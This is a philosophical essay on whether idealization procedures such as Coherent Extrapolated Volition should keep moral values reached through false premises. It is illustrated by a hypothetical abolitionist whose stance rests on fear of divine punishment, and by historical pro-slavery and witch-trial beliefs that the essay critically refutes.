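In reflective equilibrium, the campaigner adjusts his own principles and judgments until they fit together, without relying on a fully informed adviser. The philosopher Norman Daniels, building on John Rawls's work, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, people look for principles that fit the judgments they already have. In the wide version, they also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for each, and background beliefs about psychology, society, religion and the like. They can revise any of these in light of the others.

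The campaigner starts with a judgment that the slave trade is an abomination, a principle that a nation should not do what God forbids, and a background belief that God governs nations and punishes them. If he loses the background belief, he has less reason to accept the principle, and he needs another one to support his judgment. He might try the principle that nobody may own another person for profit, and test it on other cases. Press gangs force men into the navy without owning them, so this principle doesn't condemn the gangs. But they do take away the men's liberty, so he may want a broader principle, and could end up condemning more than he did before.

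A firm judgment can thus outlast the theory behind it. An astronomer who gives up a theory of eclipses can still believe that the sun went dark on Tuesday. The campaigner's moral judgment has less support, though, because other people can confirm the eclipse. Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium merely rearranges our moral prejudices, since people who begin with bad judgments can make them fit together too. Daniels answered that in the wide version any belief can be revised, and that background theories give people a way to criticize judgments they would like to keep. A planter may have to explain why his principles allow the enslavement of Africans but not of Englishmen. His usual answers are false claims about Africans, so he will struggle to defend his position once somebody corrects them. He could still make his position consistent by giving up the idea that people have equal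 worth.

Rawls also wanted people to set aside judgments they made when upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from a particular answer. The campaigner was afraid when he first condemned the trade, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude his judgment before he had compared it with anything. The sensible remedy is to ask him again when he is calm. By 1790, with the surgeon's account fresh in his mind, he would probably condemn the trade even without the fear. If we had asked him in 1787, a week after the sermon, he might have stopped condemning it once he was calm.

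### CEV, clause by clause

CEV combines several corrections and applies them to all of humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend exploring a family of proposals that includes CEV, partly because every moral theory they consider seems to go badly wrong if a very powerful machine enforces it literally. For example, a machine that aimed only to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Yudkowsky defines CEV in a list of phrases he calls poetic, then explains each one. We can apply them to the campaigner.

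Under the condition *if we knew more*, he learns that there will be no punishment, as he would under Brandt's procedure. He also learns everything else that bears on the question, including what the captives think of it.

Yudkowsky uses *thought faster* to mean thinking longer and better as well. The campaigner works out what follows from what he has learned and notices, for instance, that ending the trade will not free anyone already enslaved.

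Yudkowsky illustrates the step "were more the people we wished we were" with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Yet Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants, because it would horrify Fred if his hatred faded. If the campaigner wishes he were more compassionate, the same step strengthens his sympathy. If he wishes only to be more obedient to God, it's not clear what the step does for him once he stops believing.

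Yudkowsky wants to predict what people would decide if they "had grown up farther together", not what they would decide alone in a padded cell. The campaigner's views would therefore develop in contact with other people's, and he might spend years talking to Ottobah Cugoano, and also to planters.

The campaigner is one person among hundreds of millions, and the AI acts only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", meaning on wishes that people broadly share after the idealization. Yudkowsky says this is not a simple majority vote, because a mild, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might not outweigh a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. In 1790 most Europeans who favoured slavery gained little from it, while enslaved people had every reason to oppose it strongly and didn't need to believe in divine punishment to do so. If the procedure counts enslaved people, its result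 depends much less on what happens to the campaigner's sympathy.

Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", people have a say in which of their own desires count. The campaigner of 1790 thinks he ought to fear God and would want his fear included, though once corrected he would presumably want it left out.

Yudkowsky also wants to know how reliable each prediction is. "Spread" means that a person's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, and "muddle" means that they contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The distance is short if the campaigner would readily agree that the captives matter even without God's anger, and medium if he would need years of education and argument to see it.

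The later version on Arbital reduces the changes in each person to three: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control. In one example of self-knowledge, an activist wants green shoes outlawed and thinks he is acting out of goodness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change his mind. The campaigner's printout would show a lot of fear. That might embarrass him and make him distrust the whole cause, but he would also see his sympathy for the captives. Self-knowledge could therefore keep him from mistaking his sympathy for fear and discarding both.

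### Predicting that a wish will outlast its myth

Yudkowsky can stipulate that Fred would still want to be free of hatred after he stopped believing the myth about beings of pure energy, but an AI or anyone else predicting what a real person would want needs evidence.

Some facts in the story make it more likely that Fred's wish will last. He already believes that hatred is a bad reason to kill, and that belief isn't about celestial beings. He could also fulfil part of his wish without them, since a human being can learn to hate less. If he had wanted only to be made of energy, he would have been left with nothing to pursue. Still, these facts don't guarantee that the wish will last. Fred might have thought hatred beneath him only because he expected to be a higher being one day, and he might come to see it as natural for the animal he really is.

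The best evidence about the campaigner would come from situations where fear and sympathy would lead him to respond differently. A man who only feared punishment would be satisfied once Parliament ended the trade, because that would end the nation's guilt. If he went on worrying about a particular woman already sold in Jamaica, his fear would not explain it. We could also ask whether his sympathy rose and fell with his fear. If he felt as sorry for the captives in a calm year as in a year of hurricanes, his sympathy probably no longer depended on his fear.

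Studies of people who have left religion are less useful here. They can show that former believers keep many of their values on average, but we can't learn from them which kind of person the campaigner is. Someone who hopes that abolition will survive may also be too ready to predict that it will. Yudkowsky's idea of spread offers some protection against this bias because it lets the prediction be uncertain. If the campaigner keeps his sympathy in 70 percent of the ways his life might reasonably go, an AI should report that figure rather than treat it as settled that he wants abolition.

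### Choosing where to begin

So far we have corrected a man who already feels sympathy. Suppose we instead go back to 1780 and rerun history without the belief that God punishes nations. The preacher gives a different sermon in 1787, and the campaigner never wonders what made God angry and never reads the surgeon's account. He never develops any sympathy, so the procedure has none to take away. He uses sugar all his life and hardly thinks about where it comes from.

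The same difference appears with people today. Someone who learned in childhood that slavery is wrong will almost certainly still think so after we correct her beliefs. To work out what she would have thought had nobody ever feared divine punishment, we have to guess how two centuries of history would have gone. Britain would probably have ended the slave trade anyway, perhaps later, and her opinion would probably be much the same. But that answer depends on our guess about history, which we don't need to make if we only correct her beliefs.

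*Normative extrapolated volition*, which presents extrapolation as a theory of what is right, gives a reason not to rerun history. It holds that what a person means by "right" is fixed by extrapolating from that person's actual mind at a particular moment. If I imagine taking a pill that makes me want to kill people, I should conclude that I would want to do wrong, not that killing would become right. Likewise, today's opponent of slavery can say that a version of herself who grew up indifferent to it would have been mistaken.

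That is a real argument for beginning with people as they are, and it doesn't depend on liking the answer. But a slaveholder in 1780 could use it to say that a version of himself with abolitionist parents would have been the mistaken one. The argument explains why each of us reasons from our own values, but it doesn't settle whose values an AI should begin with.

CEV begins with everyone alive when the AI starts. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self" and can't rely on wisdom the person does not yet have. He also thinks programmers would be wrong to choose whom to include by their own standard of wisdom. If the ancient Greeks had followed this advice, they would have had to include their slaves, which might have mattered more than anything they learned. A rule that included only citizens, or only people the citizens thought wise, would have left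 out those with the strongest objection to slavery.

### Choosing the order of corrections

The order in which we correct the campaigner's beliefs can matter. Suppose the surgeon's account is the only evidence he has read, and that his motives have invented strengths of 6 for fear and 2 for sympathy. He takes an interest in the trade only while his motives add up to more than 3, because the subject is unpleasant and he has a business to run. The full evidence would raise his sympathy to 5.

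| Order | After the first correction | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the ships, then no punishment | Fear 6, sympathy 5: he stays interested | Sympathy 5: he stays interested |
| No punishment, then evidence about the ships | Sympathy 2: he loses interest | He doesn't read the evidence, and sympathy stays at 2 |

The same two facts are available in both cases, but in the second the campaigner never takes in the evidence, because he has lost the fear that would have made him read it. A procedure that made him absorb both facts whatever his mood would reach 5 in either order. Predicting what he would do if we told him the truth and left him alone does not come close to such a procedure, but Brandt's repeated exposure does, since the person must keep returning to all the relevant information.

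Arguments are harder to deal with than facts. If the campaigner first hears that morality is about reducing suffering, he may dismiss a later argument about property rights as an excuse. If he hears the property argument first, he may treat the captives' suffering as regrettable but beside the point. Even his mood that day could affect which argument he comes to trust, and so how he hears all the others. However long he thought, he might still reach different positions depending on his mood and the order of the arguments.

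CEV also has this problem at a higher level. Yudkowsky notes that we can't ask which definition of wisdom people would choose if they were wiser, because we would already need a definition to make them wiser. So the process has to start with other improvements, such as making people know more and think faster, then ask the improved people what wisdom is, and use their answer to ask again. He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different results, each endorsed by the people who reach it. He would let the designers try a second order of steps if the first produced no agreement, but not search every possible order for a result they liked.

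One reply to these worries is to run the extrapolation in many orders and keep only what the results have in common. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open where the results vary, and Arbital similarly says that it should ignore questions on which extrapolated wishes don't agree. This works well for Arbital's example, pizza toppings, but less well for slavery. If 80 of 100 orders led to support for abolition and the AI judged this too uncertain to act on, it would leave things as they were. That would keep slavery illegal today, but in 1790 it would have allowed the slave trade to continue.

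Another reply is that we don't need a unique answer, because most of the results would be far better than what we have now. That may be true overall, but anyone who picked one of those 100 orders at random would have a one-in-five chance of losing abolition.

A subjectivist also has trouble explaining why one order is better than another. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Gwern's essay, the philosopher David Enoch compares idealization to making sure that a watch's battery is charged. We do this because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to care about the battery. Likewise, if the campaigner's informed attitudes make things valuable rather than detect their value, no order of arguments can be more accurate than another. *Normative extrapolated volition* offers a partial answer,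 that people have their own standards for distinguishing valid arguments from things that merely change their minds, such as a spinning pattern that somehow hacked the brain. The campaigner would reject a method that changed his view by exhausting him, but he may have no preference about which of two honest arguments he hears first.

### Dropping a value or translating it

Some of the campaigner's values are about God himself. He wants Britain to be at peace with God, and he regards the captives as people he will have to answer for. If God doesn't exist, the procedure must either drop these values or find something real for them to be about.

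De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies this problem in machines. Designers define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For instance, designers might tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case, and describes how the person then has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view of the world.

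De Blanc's solution is to translate. He looks for a rule that matches each state in the new model with the state, or mixture of states, in the old model that it most resembles. The new state then takes its value from the old ones:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*₀(*o*)

Here *U*₀(*o*) is the value of an old state *o*, *U*₁(*s*) is the value of a new state *s*, and φ(*o* | *s*) is the weight with which *s* matches *o*. To find the weights, de Blanc also looks for a rule that translates in the other direction, and chooses the pair of rules that makes the two models' predictions, once translated, agree as closely as possible about how the agent's actions change its situation and what it will observe.

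He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search matched the old ends with the new ends, and matched the new middle position about half and half with the two old positions between the ends. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same matching would give full value to that position in the longer corridor and about half to the middle.

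De Blanc's method can't settle the campaigner's case, since it works only for small models with a limited number of states, but it helps to show how the answer depends on the way we match old states to new ones. Suppose the campaigner's old model has two states. In one the trade continues, God is angry and disaster is coming. In the other the trade has ended, God is content and Britain is safe. His new model also has two states, one with the trade and one without, and no disaster is coming in either. If we match the states by what happens to the captives, the new state with the trade takes the value of the old state with the trade, and he still wants abolition. If we match them by what happens to Britain, both new states correspond to the old state in which Britain was safe, so he has no reason to prefer either.

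Both are translations, and de Blanc's criterion would rank them by how well the models predict each other. It would not take into account which part of the old state the campaigner cared about. We would still have to find out what his concern depended on before we could translate his values.

People in online debates about the problem disagree about whether such a change alters a person's values. One participant compares a believer to a child who comes home expecting a cake but finds that his mother was too busy to bake it. The child still values cake, and has only learned that there isn't one. Similarly, someone who stops believing in God may have valued a sense of purpose or goodness towards others, and can pursue those directly. On this view, real values always survive a change in our picture of the world. But if we only call a value real when it survives, the claim is true by definition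 and can't help us predict what the campaigner will keep.

Others in the debate reply that a believer may think everything else matters because of God, whereas the child's other interests don't depend on whether there is cake. A devout person might even refuse to accept that the unbeliever he could become would be carrying on his life. If the campaigner's faith is like this, the correction may leave him with some new values and no strong claim to speak for the man he was before.

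*Normative extrapolated volition* is more hopeful about translation. When physicists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they concluded that this is what warmth is, not that nothing is warm. The author thinks we can rescue our sense of rightness in the same way, by working out what it was about all along. The campaigner could say that when he felt he must answer to God for the captives, he was dimly aware that he had to answer to the captives themselves.

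Whether he would be right to say so depends on how much his old idea has in common with the new one. Heat still burns us after we learn what it is, but answering to the captives is only partly like answering to God. It still requires him to stop harming them, though without the threat of punishment, and the captives may forgive him or refuse to. A follower of Hume could say that he has lost one belief and formed another. His sympathy for the captives doesn't raise this difficulty, because they exist and he can go on caring about them without deciding what his feelings about God were really about.

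## Weighing the case for correcting mistaken premises

So far we have worried about what the campaigner might lose when someone corrects his false belief. Slavery's defenders also held false beliefs, and anyone who hesitates to correct the campaigner's has to decide whether to correct theirs.

### False beliefs that defended slavery

In the ninth chapter of Genesis, Noah gets drunk and lies naked in his tent. His son Ham sees him, and when Noah wakes he curses Ham's son Canaan to be "a servant of servants". Many white Americans before the Civil War took this as proof that God meant Africans to be slaves. Josiah Priest, a popular historian, made this argument in *Bible Defence of Slavery* (1851). Haynes's *Original Dishonor* examines more than fifty documents that used the story to justify slavery. Some historians, notably Eugene Genovese, think scholars have exaggerated the story's role,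 according to Christianity Today's *Original Sin*.

Almost every step of this reading is mistaken. As Goldenberg (2017) explains in *Black and Slave*, the story doesn't mention skin colour. Readers connected Ham with Africa largely because they mistakenly thought his name came from a Hebrew word for "black" or "hot". Versions in which Noah's curse brings both blackness and slavery first became common in the Muslim world, after the seventh-century conquests greatly increased the supply of African slaves. People seem to have developed the belief to explain an existing practice.

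Correcting it might therefore have changed less than we would hope. Anyone who opened a Bible could see that Noah cursed Canaan and that Genesis does not make Canaan the ancestor of Black Africans. David Barrow made this objection in print in 1808, as the historian Mark Noll recounts in *Battle for the Bible* (2006). He offered to accept the biblical case for slavery if America's cotton planters turned out to be Hebrews, found some Canaanites to enslave, and moved their business to the Middle East. Priest's book first came out 35 years later, under a different title.

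Other defenders of slavery appealed to science. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician, taught polygenesis, the doctrine that the human races had separate origins and could not change (Penn and Slavery Project, *Josiah Clark Nott*, 2025). *Types of Mankind*, which he wrote with George Gliddon, was 800 pages long and went through nine editions (Understanding Race, *Morton Race Table*). Refuting polygenesis took more than a careful reading of Genesis. Keel (2013) regards it as a true science for its time because its supporters collected data scrupulously.

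The curse and polygenesis can't both be true, because the curse assumes that Black people descend from Noah like everyone else. Many Southern Christians rejected polygenesis while defending slavery, but *‘The offspring of infidelity’*, a dissertation, finds that many white Christians adopted it after the Civil War to attack racial equality. In a speech quoted by Zondervan Academic, Alexander Stephens, the Confederate vice president, said that Black people were fitted for slavery "by nature, or by the curse against Canaan". He seems to have cared more about the conclusion than about which premise led to it.

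Defenders of slavery used figures from the 1840 census, which listed one in 144 Black people in the free states as insane or "idiots", compared with one in 1,558 in the slave states. In April 1844 the Secretary of State, John C. Calhoun, cited the census to the British minister as proof that Black people were worse off wherever states had freed them. According to IBW21, the doctor Edward Jarvis was one of the few people in this controversy who admitted a mistake and switched sides. In *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844), he compared the figures town by town. The census had counted 133 white patients at the state hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, as Black, and had listed insane Black residents in several Maine towns where it recorded no Black residents at all.

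According to the Library of Virginia's *Slavery, Madness and the 1840 Census* (2020), when Congress pressed Calhoun to investigate, he chose William Weaver, a slaveholder who had run the census. Weaver admitted the Worcester mistake but defended the rest, and nobody ever corrected the official figures. A physician wrote in *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* that he knew critics had found gross errors. He corrected the one in Massachusetts, arrived at one in 163 for the free states, and still concluded that slavery protected people from insanity. We get the same figure by subtracting the 133 patients in Worcester and leaving every other error in place. In 1857, thirteen years after Jarvis's paper, *Black and White Insanity* still reported that one in fourteen free Black people in Maine had been insane.

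### Two sides with one Bible

In October 1845 two ministers debated slavery in Cincinnati for eight hours a day over four days, having agreed to treat the Bible as their only authority. Nathan Rice argued methodically from the texts that the Bible nowhere calls slavery evil in itself. Jonathan Blanchard, an abolitionist, kept returning to the Bible's general principles of justice and to the verse in which God makes all nations of one blood. Noll says that Rice out-argued Blanchard on particular passages. The early churches had included slaveholders, and Leonard Bacon, a Connecticut minister who wanted to condemn slavery as a sin, feared that any method of interpreting them away would "get rid of everything".

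Suppose both men were wrong to accept the Bible's authority. Correcting that premise would remove the basis for Rice's case, but also for much of Blanchard's.

The same is true of belief in providence, which British campaigners used against the slave trade. *Providence and Prestige* (Wise, 2026) shows how Southern ministers used it to defend slavery. They reasoned that if slavery existed under God's government and made people rich, God must approve of it. The belief also suited their careers. Basil Manly, a leading Baptist, privately doubted the morality of slavery in the 1820s but no longer did by 1835, when he was a wealthy slaveholder. Defeat in the Civil War shook the ministers' confidence that they could read God's will in events.

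A narrower correction, about race, would have separated the two sides better. In a later book quoted by Christianity Today, Noll points out that Scripture mentions almost no African slaves and gives no credible instruction to enslave only Africans. Rice's supporters could have accepted this without rejecting any verse. A few ministers did argue that the Bible condemned slavery as Americans practised it, but they persuaded hardly anyone. *Both Read the Same Bible*, McKenzie's review of Noll's work, explains that white people in both the North and the South assumed that slavery in the Bible meant Black slavery. Patheos' *Slavery and ‘the question of how to interpret the Bible’* observes that Black Christians had the same Bible but no such dispute among themselves. So the most important false belief was about race, and correcting it would have hurt Rice's side far more than Blanchard's.

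### Whether slavery needed false beliefs

In an online discussion of CEV, one writer argues that cruel institutions such as American slavery needed false beliefs to survive. If so, an idealization of our values would rule out slavery just by correcting those beliefs, without assuming in advance that slavery was wrong. As evidence, the writer cites the effort that slavery's defenders put into bad arguments, which would be hard to explain if they hadn't needed those arguments.

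Another participant answers that slavery required only that white people not care much about Black people. False beliefs such as the curse of Ham made it easier not to care, but beliefs he also considers false, such as that we are all children of the same God, made it easier to care. He thinks neither attitude requires a false belief.

The second writer seems right about slaveholders. In 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry wrote to thank a Quaker for one of Anthony Benezet's books against slavery. Henry said he kept slaves because living without them was inconvenient, and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." He had no false belief about slavery to correct, but he still owned slaves when he died in 1799. The first writer also suggests that people care more about others whose personal details they know, but planters knew far more about the people they enslaved than any petitioner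 in London did.

The first writer is more convincing about bystanders. A third participant suggests that Northern voters had little stake in slavery but could help to end it, so its defenders had good reason to persuade them that enslaved people were happy. Correcting that belief might have turned many voters against slavery even if no planter changed his mind.

### The end of witch trials

Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, European courts executed about 60,000 people for witchcraft. These executions look like the best case for correcting mistaken premises, because nobody can want to execute witches while believing that witches don't exist.

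In *Mere Christianity* (1952), C. S. Lewis argues that the end of witch executions was an advance in knowledge, not in morals. If we really believed that some of our neighbours were using powers from the devil to kill people, he says, we would agree that they deserved to die. We wouldn't call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he thought there were no mice. Lewis is right that the change needn't have made anyone kinder, but he passes over how the courts decided who was a witch. A judge could believe in witches and still refuse to torture suspects or to convict them on a neighbour's word.

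Some judges did refuse, which complicates the link between the belief and the killing. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and colleagues (2024) point out that people had believed in witchcraft for centuries before large-scale hunts began. A new theory of witchcraft appeared in the fifteenth century, and cities began persecutions after printers published treatises about it and neighbouring cities held trials.

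The trials also declined before everyone stopped believing in witches. Hannam notes that they were fairly common before 1650 and rare fifty years later, and that historians agree little about why. In a history edited by Ankarloo and Clark, Brian Levack devotes much more space to sceptical judges and cautious procedure than to changes in belief. For example, the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar investigated many confessions after a trial at Logroño in 1610 and found no good evidence that any of the witchcraft had happened. After that, the Inquisition largely stopped executing people for witchcraft. Its officials could make this change without denying that witches could exist, because it only required them to stop treating a frightened person's confession as proof.

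### Whether the record favours correction

I think the record favours correction overall. The false beliefs used to defend slavery and witch trials were mostly about the victims. Planters said that enslaved people were a separate species, or cursed, or happier as they were, and correcting these beliefs would have removed the excuse for harming them. Many of the abolitionists' errors were about slavery's effects on Britain, such as that it would bring disaster or that it cost more than free labour. Without these errors, they could still have objected to the suffering of the enslaved.

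Tallying the good and bad effects of false beliefs can't settle whether to correct them. We could count the curse of Ham as one false belief or as four, and we would need to know how much depended on each, which historians can seldom tell us. The tally also includes only wrongs that people have already recognized. Future generations may conclude that some of our false beliefs support practices we don't yet see as wrong, which would be another reason to correct those beliefs.

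Even a reliable tally would measure only the average effect of correcting false beliefs. Suppose that correcting ten false beliefs would weaken nine great wrongs and one great advance. If we had to correct all ten or none, we should correct them all. But if we could choose which to correct, the tally would give us no reason to correct the one that supports the advance.

### Keeping only the helpful errors

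Someone might therefore propose to correct the belief in the curse of Ham and leave the campaigner's fear of punishment alone. To sort errors in this way, we would already have to know that slavery is wrong. As Lewis says, anyone who calls one morality better than another is measuring both by a standard different from either. He concludes that this standard must exist independently of what people think. An idealizing subjectivist can reject that conclusion but still accept that sorting errors requires some standard. Arbital makes a similar complaint about defining progress as movement towards liberal democratic values, since this presumes that we already know the answer.

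If we do have a standard for judging which errors are helpful, we can use it to oppose slavery directly, without the error. A policy of keeping helpful errors also depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, and a planter who kept the errors he found helpful would have kept the curse of Ham, which was used to justify slavery.

The best reply is that knowing what is right doesn't make other people act on it. A doctor may know why her patient should stop smoking, but he may stop only because he wrongly thinks his next cigarette will kill him. A member of Parliament in 1787 might have had excellent reasons for abolition and still have needed frightened petitioners. This reply works for someone running a campaign, who needs fear to get people to meetings. It has less force in an idealization, because an idealization only has to work out what people would want.

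### Support that fails when the error comes out

A practical argument for correction is that support based on an error lasts only until someone exposes it. Suppose a reform depends on a false belief that has a 5 percent chance of being exposed each year. The reform then has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty.

Exposing a false premise can also discredit the sound reasons that campaigners gave alongside it. Of the 79 places where Jarvis and his colleagues said that the census listed more insane Black people than Black residents, Weaver found 11 where Jarvis had misread the numbers. These errors barely weakened the case against the census, but the *Charleston Mercury* claimed that Weaver had "utterly demolished" the critics, according to the Library of Virginia. If a few honest mistakes could help the other side this much, a movement that relied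 on a known falsehood would be taking a much greater risk.

Some errors, however, survive exposure. The figure for Maine lasted more than a decade after it was exposed because the people who repeated it wanted it to be true. And a reform may need its original support for only a few years, just as an arch needs its wooden frame only until the stones hold one another up. If an advance will soon gain other support, the danger is in correcting the error too early. So the fragility argument is a reason to find better grounds for abolition and tell people about them, preferably before removing the old ones. An idealization that simply deleted the campaigner's belief would cause the collapse that the argument is meant to prevent.

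### Leaving people deceived

Even if a false belief were certain to last and do good, we might object to leaving someone in error so that he goes on behaving well. Doing so treats him as a tool. He thinks he is deciding what to do, but the person who knows the truth is deciding for him, by a method that works only as long as he doesn't find out. Kant's ethics forbids using people this way, and most of us would resent it if a friend did it to us.

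If the diamond is in the other box, a friend who gives Fred the box he asked for isn't helping him. Likewise, if the campaigner wants only to protect Britain from disaster, encouraging him to spend twenty years on petitions isn't helping him, though it may help many other people.

The best reply is that those other people, the captives, have a claim to respect too, and slave traders violate it far more seriously than the silent friend violates the campaigner's. Saying nothing is also different from lying. A man who invents a prophecy about hurricanes wrongs everyone who believes him, and does much more wrong than a neighbour who doubts the prophecy but doesn't interrupt the sermon. Most people don't think they have a duty to correct every mistake they hear. But if the campaigner asks his friend directly whether God will punish Britain, the friend should tell him the truth, and could also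 tell him about the ships.

An idealization raises a different problem, because it can correct a model of the campaigner without telling him anything. Designers who leave his error in the model deceive nobody as long as they say so. But it would be dishonest to tell him that the result is what he would want if he knew the facts.

### Clifford's shipowner

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He has doubts about the ship but talks himself out of them by remembering how many storms it has survived and by trusting in Providence. It sinks with everyone on board, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, although he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thinks he would have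 been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

On this view, a good result doesn't excuse a badly formed belief. Clifford also thought that whenever we believe something because it is convenient, we encourage the people around us to do the same, and we all get a little worse at doubting and testing. For example, many Southern defenders of slavery welcomed the false census figures and went on to take seriously Samuel Cartwright's 1851 claim that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania.

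The American philosopher William James argued in an 1896 reply to Clifford that some important choices can't wait for evidence, and that confidence can help make a belief come true. A campaigner who believes abolition can succeed makes success more likely. That is a fair defence of hope, but believing that God would punish Britain could not make it happen.

A better defence of the campaigner is that, unlike the shipowner, he had ordinary grounds for believing that God punishes nations and had not stifled any doubts about it. Clifford might still say that he should have inquired further, but his mistake was mostly honest, and people can make such mistakes without becoming generally credulous. Isaac Newton, for example, spent years on alchemy without losing his ability as a physicist.

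Clifford's warning applies better to those of us who know the belief is false and protect it because we like its effects. We aren't believing anything without evidence, but we are getting used to asking whether a claim is useful before we ask whether it is true, and the next useful claim may be one we can't check.

### From a bad origin to a bad conclusion

These arguments concern whether to correct the false premise. They don't show that a value reached through it is mistaken. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists confirmed the ring structure by experiment. Lewis makes the same point about morality. Some of his correspondents thought morality must be a mere convention because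 we learn it from parents and teachers, and he answered that we learn the multiplication table from them too.

The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that his belief came from the pill should stop trusting it until he has checked a history book. The belief is still true, but the discovery takes away his reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced the same belief whoever had won.

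A debunking argument of this kind avoids the genetic fallacy if it shows that a belief came from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true, and concludes only that the person isn't justified in holding the belief without some other reason. Part of the campaigner's thinking is open to such an argument. Hurricanes would have struck the West Indies however the traders treated their captives, so if he condemned the trade only because of the storms, his judgment had no connection with what was wrong with it. The argument doesn't apply to what he learned from the surgeon's description of the ship, even though fear led him to the book. If the captives had travelled in comfort, an honest surgeon would have said so, and the campaigner would have had less to condemn.

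Sharon Street applied this kind of reasoning to all our values in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value, for instance by favouring ancestors who cared for their children. This is a problem for realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with those truths, our values would match them only by great luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and reached it by letting the wind and tides steer. If realists say instead that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, Street answers that biology has a simpler explanation, which is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for them was right.

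Katia Vavova replied in 2014 that this argument is either too weak or too strong. If it shows only that we can't prove our moral beliefs reliable without relying on some of them, the same is true of our senses, which we still trust. If it is supposed to show that our moral beliefs are probably wrong, we need some idea of what is right to compare them with, and Street has asked us to set all such ideas aside. A more limited debunking argument doesn't have this problem. For example, we can use Hebrew and history, neither of which is in doubt, to show that people read the curse of Ham into Genesis.

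I think Vavova's reply is good, but an idealizing subjectivist may not need it. Street concludes that values depend on our attitudes, not that nothing matters. If so, selection didn't have to lead us to any truth beyond those attitudes. For a subjectivist, then, the campaigner's sympathy can't be mistaken merely because of how he acquired it. It would be mistaken only if it failed by standards he would accept on reflection.

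Discrediting a reason also doesn't disprove its conclusion. If God will punish Britain for the slave trade, Britain should end it. But the fact that God will not punish Britain doesn't imply that Britain may continue the trade. Suppose a campaigner is 60 percent sure, from his reading, that Britain should end the trade, and a sermon on divine punishment raises this to 90 percent. When he learns that the sermon was wrong, he should go back to 60 percent, not lower.

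The same rule applies to slavery's defenders. Jarvis showed that the census was worthless as evidence about insanity, but not that freedom was good for anyone's mind. Refuting the curse of Ham did not prove that slavery was wrong either. Still, when able people spend decades defending something and keep producing arguments like these, we have some reason to suspect that they have nothing better. The abolitionists did have better arguments. Ottobah Cugoano warned that God would punish slavery, but in the same book he also argued that slavery is theft.

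## Choosing what an idealization should keep

Ottobah Cugoano would still have had a case against slavery if he had stopped believing in divine punishment. Many other people had no second argument ready, so anyone who designs an idealization has to decide what to do with values that people reached through a mistake. The designer could accept whatever values result from correcting the mistake, or keep a moral advance only if an independent reason still supports it. They could also start from what people value now, whatever its history, protect chosen convictions outright, or let living people veto the result.

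### A value that many readers don't share

Most readers want abolition to survive, so they may favour whichever rule saves it. We can guard against this by testing the rules on a value many readers don't hold. The Lankavatara Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, teaches that through rebirth every living being has at some time been our mother, father or child, so people who eat meat are eating their family. Pythagoras and his followers in ancient Greece also believed in rebirth. In a story told by the poet Xenophanes, Pythagoras asked a man to stop beating a puppy because he recognized a dead friend's voice in its cries.

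Suppose a woman gives up meat because she believes that any pig may once have been her mother, and suppose that nobody is ever reborn. As with the campaigner, a false religious belief made her care about creatures she would otherwise have ignored, and when she looked into how farmers treat them, she found true things to object to. If we favour a rule that keeps his value and discards hers, we should be able to name a difference between them other than that hers conflicts with our own eating habits.

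### Accepting whatever the correction yields

The simplest rule is to run the best procedure we have and accept the answer. This rule prevents anyone from restoring a favourite value afterwards, and it allows people to make large moral discoveries about themselves. Yudkowsky guesses that we will one day regard some ordinary practices as crimes, such as sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. If we insist on keeping every value we now hold, we can't discover that one of them is wrong.

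But this rule requires a lot of trust in the procedure, and we saw that the campaigner's result could depend on which of two facts he heard first. Yudkowsky doesn't trust his own proposal that far. He thinks it would be silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, but he also writes that CEV "has no moral authority", and that if it disagreed with him he wouldn't be obliged to change his mind.

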